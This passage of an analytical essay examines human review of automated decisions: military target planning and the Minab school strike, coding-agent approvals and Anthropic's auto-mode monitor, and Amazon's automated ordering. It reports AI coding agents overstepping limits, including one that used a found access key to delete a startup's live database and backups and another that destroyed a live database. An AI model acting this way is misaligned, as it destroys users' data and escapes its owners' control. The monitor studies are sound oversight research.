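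Checking a plan is often easier than making one, though. A battle manager who could not have put together a workable combination of aircraft, weapons and data links in 19 minutes may still be able to look up whether one weapon works through cloud. The 48% figure also comes from unfamiliar problems, and people would probably plan and check better in situations they had trained for.

Software could also give reviewers more time. If it drafts a plan in one minute instead of 19, the battle manager could spend the other 18 minutes checking it, unless commanders use that time for other work. In May 2026, the Air Force ran a larger experiment called MASH, which linked a tool that identified possible targets with one that matched weapons to them and one that produced courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia, a participant quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*,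 said that a task used to take the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that they completed five or six in that time with the software. The team had used the time saved to do more tasks, which left about ten minutes for each, including any checking.

Linking the tools also makes their output harder to check. If the first tool misidentifies an object, the other two may produce a workable plan for attacking the wrong thing. A reviewer who asks only whether the final plan is workable would approve it.

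The published results do not show which interpretation is right. DASH 2 compared people working alone with people using the tools, and Air Force researchers collected data on performance and workload. But the published figures cover the speed, number and validity of options, and none shows what share of faulty options reviewers caught. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a further DASH experiment in 2026 in which software assessed each run as it happened, but it gives no figures for viability or for faults caught. Ohlund wants future experiments to use ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These would be more realistic, but they would also make it harder to agree on which plans are faulty.

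### Planning software in military commands

While the Air Force was still experimenting, the Pentagon began to introduce similar software more widely. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, included a project called Agent Network in its January 2026 AI strategy. The project covers decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The Pentagon launched it in June with the commands responsible for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe.

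According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents in the Agent Network continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The department says that the system does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Even so, the agents do much of the filtering that determines which developments reach the commander, and nobody can correct an option that is never presented. The promise of options within seconds also leaves open how long the commander will have to examine them.

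The department promises rigorous testing and oversight, but its announcement includes no results. A defence intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that offices across the department were enthusiastically building their own agents, and that tracking how each one performed was a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026).

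An earlier project, Thunderforge, began in 2025 with the Indo-Pacific and European commands. According to MeriTalk, its agents are meant to run simulated wargames and refine courses of action themselves. This could remove many weak plans before a person spends time on them, but the wargames, like the rover's digital twin, are only as reliable as their data.

Some US combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations in a region or provide a service worldwide, already use AI in their planning. In DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI*, General Randall Reed, who leads Transportation Command, described how it uses AI to generate options for moving forces. It passes these to Strategic Command, which manages the nuclear arsenal and uses them to develop its own options. Strategic Command's planners may therefore start from a list that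 software at another headquarters has already shortened. Admiral Richard Correll, who leads Strategic Command, said a human would remain in the loop for decisions about nuclear capabilities.

Transportation Command also built new tools during the 2026 war with Iran. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that its technical staff made about 33 apps in the first two weeks. They worked on the Maven Smart System, a data platform that the military also used for targeting in that war. The command's chief AI officer asked for a working first version of each tool within 24 hours. By contrast, General Claude had said that two weeks was too short to build the necessary checks into the DASH tools, and that a system for real use would take longer.

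The apps that Vincent describes summarised information and did not choose weapons, so a mistake would usually matter less, though it could still affect a plan. One app picked out diplomatic cables that might affect the command's work, including those about restrictions on flying over other countries. If it missed a restriction, planners might choose a route the aircraft could not use. Another app summarised the previous day's movements in about 15 seconds, a job that had taken four or five people hours. Those people would have seen the underlying records and might have noticed something odd in them.

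AI could also make planning for air operations much faster. The US military traditionally plans each day's flights on a 72-hour cycle, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that AI could allow the military to reconsider that timetable. CSET says the main obstacle is access to data, much of which individual units keep in slides or their own spreadsheets. Until the software can use those records, the people who keep them may be the reviewers best placed to notice that a plan relies on a missing or outdated figure.

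## Target review in the 2026 air campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. The US military used the Maven Smart System to help choose its targets. This is the same data platform that Transportation Command's technical staff built their apps on. On the first day, missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. US records still listed the site as a military facility, and nobody who reviewed the target corrected the records in time.

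### From intelligence file to approved strike

The military selects some targets in advance and finds others during the fighting. It calls the first kind deliberate targets, and most fixed sites, such as bases, belong to it. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, drew on interviews with former military leaders to describe how a deliberate target normally reaches a strike:

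1. Analysts gather intelligence, study satellite photographs and record what they believe the site is.
2. Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, keeps the site on a target list that the US has compiled over decades. Military lawyers examine the list, and a site known to be a school would come off it.
3. In the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, reviewers look at the target again to confirm that it is legitimate. If they notice something odd, they normally ask for a further check, in which computer vision software compares satellite images for changes.

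A commander then decides whether to strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes one more optional step, target vetting, that checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

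The later steps depend heavily on the first. A lawyer who reads that a building belongs to a naval base will consider whether the US may lawfully attack a naval base. Comparing satellite images could reveal that the building has changed, but this normally happens only if a reviewer is already suspicious.

### What the Maven Smart System does

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. Palantir has since developed it into a system that covers most of the work between finding a target and attacking it. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data in a single display. It identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and generates courses of action, including which munitions to use, much as the tools in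 the Air Force's experiments did.

Since late 2024 the system has also included Claude, the model that drafted Perseverance's route. Commanders can ask the system for a list of targets of a certain type, such as radar stations, ranked by importance. After an attack, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from military work in a dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to replace it.

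Officers are supposed to review every target before anyone orders a strike, but they are much less involved in gathering and analyzing the information used to choose targets. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer praised Maven for replacing the eight or nine systems that commanders previously had to consult. This saves a great deal of time, but someone who has to consult several systems may notice that two of them disagree. A single display can hide the disagreement, or leave out a system that nobody connected to it.

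### US policy on human judgment

The main US policy on human control of weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires the military to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term. The directive does not set a minimum time for a review or specify what evidence a reviewer must see.

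The directive also does not require a person to approve every attack. It allows weapons that select and engage targets under an operator's supervision, for example to defend a base against a sudden barrage. The operator is then on the loop. A Pentagon statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* nevertheless says the directive maintains that a human operator has always been in the loop. The statement adds that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully.

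The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it probably doesn't cover software that recommends targets but cannot fire at them, even though its recommendations may determine what a weapon hits. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, argues that the military should treat the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system. The directive, as currently written, would then require realistic testing of that software and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. An audit of Maven's data sources might have found the problem that contributed to the Minab strike.

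On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, the order calls for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week after the order, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the department would manage the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Just Security, a website on national security law, still described the update as pending in late July. The deadline passed in early September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force.

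In June the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft law that would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. The directive already has a similar rule on design, and it requires the people who authorise or operate these weapons to act "with appropriate care". The main difference is that the department can rewrite its directive on its own but would need Congress to change the law.

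### What 42 targets an hour means

According to The Decoder, Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the campaign. That is about 42 an hour, or one every 86 seconds. It does not follow that each target received 86 seconds of review, because many people can review targets at the same time and can start days before the first strike. The average depends on the total hours of work:

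time per target = number of reviewers × hours each worked / number of targets

A rate of 42 targets an hour is compatible with very different review times. In one hypothetical case, ten reviewers each work one 12-hour shift and have about seven minutes per target. In another, 100 reviewers each work two such shifts in the days before the campaign and have almost two and a half hours per target. The Pentagon has not published the number of reviewers or said how many of the targets they had examined beforehand. The figure of 1,000 also refers to suggested targets, some of which reviewers may have rejected.

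Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, or 14 an hour. The later targets may have been harder to review than those struck on the first day. As US forces worked through the sites they had prepared before the war, they would have relied more on targets found during it, which had no files built up over years.

The site in Minab had been on file for years, so a lack of time on 28 February cannot fully explain why nobody noticed the school.

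### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School stands on the edge of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The building was once part of the compound. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that separate entrances had appeared by early 2016. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

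A US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and, according to the Los Angeles Times account in The Decoder, recorded them in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The note never reached the commanders. The military reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing problems with the system in 2020. The analyst had the skill and information to find the error, but no effective way to get the correction to the people choosing targets.

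The New York Times reported that the images used for the target were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, after the entrances and the play area had appeared, and may have shown reviewers signs of the school. But a wall and a yard could easily belong to a naval base, and a reviewer who had just read that the building was a naval base would have had little reason to check further. Albergotti notes that reviewers would have had to compare newer photographs with older ones to see a reason for doubt. They could also have searched the internet, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

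Counts of the dead differ. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two US cruise missiles killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). UN News (2026) reported that the mission's chair had put the toll at more than 168 in March. Amnesty International counts 156 dead, more than 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to KEYT, a California television station.

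The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Amnesty found that guided weapons had directly hit the school and 12 structures in the adjacent compound, and concluded that US forces had failed to take feasible precautions.

### What investigators have found

President Trump said on 7 March, without giving evidence, that Iran had carried out the strike. The next day the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. ProPublica notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. By 11 March a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault, according to an unnamed official cited in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation.

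The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by KEYT attributed the delay since then to the need to further examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress were demanding publication. Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth in October for a release date. Bloomberg reported two days later that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections.

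On 23 October the findings were still unpublished, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released them since. Almost everything known about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials and former officials. Among the details still missing are:

- whether Central Command carried out the optional vetting for this target;
- who reviewed it, for how long and with which images;
- whether people had already chosen the site before Maven recommended it;
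- whether Maven's display showed the age of the record.

The last of these would be especially useful. A reviewer who sees "naval facility, last confirmed 2013" has a reason to check, whereas one who sees only "naval facility" may assume that the information is current. (The date here is invented.)

### The dispute over AI's part

Several accounts attribute the Minab error to people and old data. Officials told the New York Times in March that it was human error in wartime and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who build target lists, and said that AI mostly helps the military find unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites it has already identified. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two mistaken US strikes in Afghanistan, on a medical facility in 2015 and on misidentified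 people in 2021, both before Claude became part of Maven.

Bloomberg's investigation gives the software a larger role. According to EconoTimes' summary, people involved in the internal review said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command personnel placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. The system had cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes.

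These accounts conflict on whether AI had anything to do with a fixed site like this one. Bloomberg's account is later and draws on people who took part in the review, so it deserves more weight on that point. However, its sources are anonymous, and Bloomberg does not claim that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

The old record was probably the more basic cause. If the database had identified the building as a school, Maven would have had no basis for recommending it, and the lawyers would have had grounds to remove it. Even without Maven, planners might well have chosen the site from the same database, because it was next to a military compound that US forces also attacked.

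The software could still have made reviewers more likely to miss the mistake. Nilza Amaral, of the British research institute Chatham House, worries that approval could become "a mere formality" because people rely on the machine's output. Such overreliance, known as automation bias, would be consistent with what Bloomberg's sources said about Central Command. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but that person could still have trusted a recommendation too much.

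A faster tempo also exposes a campaign to more of the errors in its target database, even if the records are no worse and the reviewers are just as careful. Suppose that one record in 500 wrongly describes a civilian building as military. If planners have time to prepare only 100 targets from the database, there will probably be no such building among them. If software lets them prepare 1,000, they should expect about two.

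Some of the causes were staffing decisions. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site before the strike, and linked this to cuts in their team and decisions about its role. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people for the work. He said that a command still has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Faster software may have made these shortages easier to tolerate, because a smaller staff could still produce a full list of targets.

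### Checking a target against other evidence

Reviewers who see only the same outdated record as the planner cannot correct it, however many of them there are or however much time they have. The engineers who checked Perseverance's route could improve it because they had ground-level photographs that the model did not have. In Minab, the equivalent evidence was a recent satellite image to compare with an old one, the business listing, or the analyst's note from 2019.

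Such a check need not take long. Looking up 1,000 sites on public maps and in recent images, at ten minutes each, would take about 167 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 14 people. The ten minutes is a guess, and some sites would need much longer. But the work is small compared with the cost of the campaign, and the military could have done most of it before the war began.

Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare targets with services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, since it can compare images and search the internet. That may be true of a system set up to do so, but according to Bloomberg's sources, Maven recommended the school on the basis of the old label. An AI system that checks targets against the same database would not catch the error.

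Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Whether this helps will depend on which sources the new checks use and whether a strike is held until someone resolves any warning. Public maps contain errors too, and an enemy could list a military site as a school, so when sources conflict, the target should be examined more closely rather than removed automatically.

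The alternative is to learn from the strikes, which is too late for the people they kill. Finding the cause also takes time. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school. According to KEYT's sources, evidence was already emerging a week after the strike, following two phases of review, that outdated intelligence was at least partly to blame. At the campaign's average rate, US forces would have struck about 2,400 more targets in that week, some of which may have come from equally old records.

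## Coding agents: approving a plan and approving each action

Coding agents write and run software on a person's instructions. A programmer who approves a bad change usually learns of the mistake much sooner than a commander who approves a bad target, and can often reverse it using version control, software that stores earlier copies of the code. Supervising an agent can still be difficult, because it may ask for approval hundreds of times in a session and some of its actions can't be undone.

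The use of coding agents is growing quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers. In 2025, 31% of developers said they used agents, and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. Anthropic says that people who use Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

### Where a person can check the work

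A developer starts a coding agent in a project folder and types a task. The model then sends requests for actions, one after another, to the harness, the software around it. These actions include reading files, editing them and running commands in the shell, a text interface that can start almost any program on the computer.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent for a page where customers can reset their passwords. The agent might read the existing login code, write the page, install a package that sends email, add a table of reset codes to the database, run the tests and fix whatever fails. The developer can review the plan before the work starts, check each step, or check the result at the end.

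A developer can ask a coding agent for a plan before it starts work. As Anthropic describes Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a proposal, and it normally cannot edit the code until the developer approves. The developer can edit the proposal in a text editor, send it back with comments or accept it. Reading the plan is a good way to notice that the agent has misunderstood the task, or that a requirement is missing, such as how long a password reset code should stay valid. The plan can't list every command, because the agent chooses many of them only after seeing the results of earlier ones.

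While the agent works, the harness can stop and ask for approval before each action. In Claude Code's manual mode, it does so before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network. These requests tend to give the reviewer little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that plans and previews of file changes give the most information, while most of the prompts people receive show a raw command on a single line. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what is in the script.

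At the end, the developer can read a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old code and the new. The diff shows exactly what will go into the program, but it may be very long. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. About half said it was hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

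A diff also leaves out anything the agent did besides changing the code. If it deleted customer records or sent a password to another website while building the reset page, the diff would look the same. To catch such things, a programmer has to review the actions too, and many careful programmers don't. Of the 105 developers in the survey who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. The survey relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, so the exact percentages matter less than the lack of a clear gap between the two groups.

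Version control doesn't cover all the damage either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collects 290 reports, and 42% of the cases of harm or demonstrated attack among them involved files outside the project. Where the outcome was known, 40% involved a loss that was at least partly permanent. The paper also presents a file system that sets an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them, so the user can review the effects of many commands at once instead of guessing at each command's effects beforehand. On 112 routine tasks, agents using this system succeeded as often as usual and interrupted the user less. It can hold back changes to files on the user's computer, but not deletions on a remote server.

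### Why a rejection is not a catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented but only 3% of its requests for permission to take individual actions.

The rejection rates don't establish that people review plans well and actions badly, because they don't measure the share of bad proposals that reviewers catch. If an agent asked permission for 1,000 commands, two of them dangerous, a perfect reviewer would refuse only those two, for a rejection rate of 0.2%. A reviewer who refused 30 harmless commands as a matter of taste and approved both dangerous ones would have a rejection rate of 3%, the same as the average Claude Code user's.

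Users can reject a plan without finding a fault in it. In Claude Code, the option reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user say what to change. Someone might choose it because they prefer a different email package, or because the plan reminded them of a requirement they had forgotten to mention. Many of these users had also asked for a plan, so they were probably ready to read it. The 39% shows that people often use plan review to change what happens next, but it doesn't measure what share of seriously faulty plans they stop.

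Developers' reasons for intervening may explain why they have more to say about plans. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% because its approach was wrong or too complicated. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A permission prompt is poorly suited to correcting an agent's direction because it covers only one step. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people distinguish between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach.

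Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex. Users' settings are better evidence of this, because they show people removing the check altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed anything written in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed.

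Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy users may still differ in other ways, but the result gives little reason to think that warning people about incidents will make them read prompts.

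### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic has directly measured how often people catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, and they worked in an environment set up for it. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

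Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, an automatic check that uses a second AI model. The company published the totals and the number of commands on which only one of the two checks succeeded. The other figures in this table come from subtracting those numbers.

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
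| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automatic check stopped 89%. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison pointed out that the automatic check would still have let 11% through.

People would have added very little as a second check. Testers refused six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the automatic check allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The first section's calculation for a reviewer working behind an automatic check assumed that the person would catch the remaining faults as easily as any others, but in this study testers caught them less than half as often.

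Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed flat. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester met only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people at different points in a session. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when the command appeared, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Fatigue would also explain only part of the problem, because testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

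One likely reason is that the testers had little to lose, since the files were not theirs and they might reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. They also knew the project less well than its owner would, which makes an out-of-place command harder to recognise. Developers working on their own code may do better, but they also have deadlines, and we can't tell from the study whether they would do better overall.

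Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make the automatic check the default in its own product. Its account leaves out how many harmless commands each side refused during the study, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands and been useless. Still, errors of this kind are unlikely to close the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

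People did much better in an independent experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compared permission designs, and the 34 participants who had to approve or deny every action, none of them software professionals, blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the assistant's task. Such actions made up seven of the 18 they saw, or 39%, compared with 2% for one planted command among 50 prompts. The descriptions were in plain language, and the participants had nothing to do except supervise.

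The experiment also counted milder faults. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone an airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. The two figures measure different things and cannot be compared directly, but they suggest that how often reviewers catch faults depends heavily on the conditions of review. Conditions are poor for reviewing a coding agent's permission prompts because faults are rare, the descriptions are technical, and the reviewer is trying to get other work done.

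### The check that replaced the prompts

Claude Code's auto mode launched on 24 March 2026, according to Willison (2026) in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It became the default for individual and team subscribers in August. Current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every subscription plan when a person works with the agent in a terminal or the code editor VS Code, but users and administrators can choose another mode. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend the approach to most of its other Claude apps.

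The mode sorts the agent's actions by how much harm they could do, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*:

1. Actions that only read or search go ahead, and so do ordinary edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse through version control.
2. A second model judges most other actions, including shell commands and anything that uses the network.
3. If the second model refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task.
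4. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person.

The second model has to judge whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the running job with the most similar name, even though that job could have belonged to someone else. A human reviewer usually reads the agent's explanation first. The second model, by contrast, receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't sway it.

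The check always blocks some kinds of action, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside service. The agent cannot override this, but the user can get around it by leaving auto mode or running the command personally. Organisations can add their own prohibitions.

In March, Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a developer whose agent takes 200 harmless actions in a day would see about one mistaken refusal, which the agent could often work around. In manual mode, the same developer might have to answer approval requests for most of those 200 actions.

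The system did less well on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It might be higher still, because the sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged, and so leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

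Anthropic could have made the system stricter. The second model first runs a quick filter, then looks more carefully at whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, or 850 in 10,000, compared with 40 in 10,000 when both stages ran. Adding the careful stage removed most of the false alarms but let more overreaching actions through. This may be sensible for everyday programming, since users who face constant false alarms would probably switch the check off. A team that maintains a bank's live systems might prefer the filter alone.

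Auto mode's miss rate fell from 17% in March to 11% in the August study, but this does not necessarily mean it improved. The August study used planted commands that were clearly dangerous, while the 52 commands in March were real ones from agents that went too far in trying to be helpful, which may be harder to catch.

### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

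These were real projects, which avoids one weakness of the tester study, but users chose their own mode rather than being randomly assigned one. If developers tend to switch to manual approval when they work on live systems, those sessions would contain more serious accidents even if manual approval were the better check. The bias could also run the other way, since people may use auto mode for long tasks, which give an agent more chances to do damage.

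Restricting the sample to flagged sessions can also make equally safe modes look very different. Suppose each mode has 1,000 sessions, six of which cause serious harm. If the safety systems flag 100 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rate of harm among flagged sessions will be 6% in manual mode and 2.4% in automatic mode. In its account, Anthropic doesn't give the share of sessions it flagged in each mode.

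The case for auto mode is therefore strongest for people who had stopped reading prompts or had switched them off. Anthropic wrote in March that the change was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. In August it still advised users to review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

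The company had just reported a human catch rate of 13.6%, so this advice makes more sense if human checks are rare. Claude Code's users can set rules that force a prompt for chosen commands and leave the rest to the automatic check. A request to alter the live database might then be the only one a developer sees all day, and the developer could take ten minutes to find out what it would do. Isolating the agent also reduces the number of prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites a figure from Anthropic that letting commands run freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, cut prompts by 84%.

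Developers seem to want this arrangement. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. But they may not review carefully when asked. The 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving most types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Anthropic has not published a catch rate for people who receive only a few important prompts. Fewer prompts would also give them less practice in recognising dangerous commands, the problem Bainbridge described in industrial control rooms.

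### A live database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of a startup called PocketOS. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that three months of customer data had disappeared in nine seconds (Baba Aissa, 2026, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*). The agent was Cursor, a coding tool from another company, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus. According to *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), it was working on a routine task when it found an access key in PocketOS's code. It used the key to reach and delete the database, then deleted the backups.

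Approving a plan would probably not have prevented this, because there would have been no reason to include deleting a database in a plan for a routine task. Reviewing the finished code would have come too late. Someone watching the screen would have had nine seconds to notice the command, understand it and stop it. A prompt just before the deletion could have prevented it, but only if the person answering read the command and realised that it concerned the live database.

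The most important missing check was a limit on the key, which evidently let whoever held it delete both the data and the backups. If the key had allowed only reading, the deletion would have failed even if someone had approved it. If the backups had required a different key, stored where the agent could not reach it, the company could have restored its data. Both precautions work even if nobody is paying attention at the right moment.

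Crane blamed Cursor and Claude, among others, while many people online blamed Crane. Both views have some merit. An agent should not use a key it finds for a purpose nobody has authorised, and Anthropic lists similar behaviour among the things auto mode should block. But auto mode is part of Claude Code and would not have protected someone using Cursor. Crane's company had also left a powerful key where an agent could read it.

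A similar accident in July had a simpler cause. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it, and backups restored only part of the data. A developer asked to approve the command could easily make the same mistake, since a command to reset a database may look identical for the live database and the test copy. Giving the agent a key that works only on the test copy would prevent the accident even if neither of them noticed the difference.

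## Amazon's retail purchasing: from planners to automatic orders

Over about a decade, Amazon handed much of its purchasing to software, and the people who used to write the orders gradually stopped even checking them. An order for too much laundry detergent does much less damage than a coding agent that deletes a live database, which can cause lasting damage in seconds. The shop can sell the surplus detergent slowly and buy less next time.

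### Hands off the Wheel

Amazon calls its buyers vendor managers. A vendor manager for the detergent brand Tide worked out how much detergent each warehouse needed, when it should arrive and what Amazon would pay, then negotiated with the brand and placed the orders. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's book, describes how senior leaders began asking in 2012 whether people needed to do this work. Ralf Herbrich joined that November as director of machine learning. His team found that textbook forecasting methods worked for perhaps 100 or 1,000 popular products but failed for products that sell only occasionally, and Amazon had 20 million products.

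Kantrowitz's book and a 2018 Bloomberg report, the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*, together show how vendor managers lost control of the orders:

1. The software's forecasts appeared in the tools vendor managers already used, and they took these into account when they ordered.
2. Software began to place orders itself, in a programme that Amazon named Hands off the Wheel in 2015. Managers could easily override it, for instance by ordering more when a brand told them about a coming advertising campaign.
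3. Amazon discouraged overrides. Anyone who made one had to justify it, and some needed approval from the head of a product category. Senior leaders set high targets for the share of actions that software should complete without human help.
4. Many vendor managers moved to other jobs.

When software began to place orders, vendor managers went from deciding on orders to supervising the software, and the targets then pushed them out of that supervisory role.

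Amazon also automated some of its negotiation with suppliers. By about 2016, suppliers who wanted to take part in its short "lightning deals" entered an offer in an online portal instead of calling a vendor manager. Software then determined whether to accept the offer and how many units to buy.

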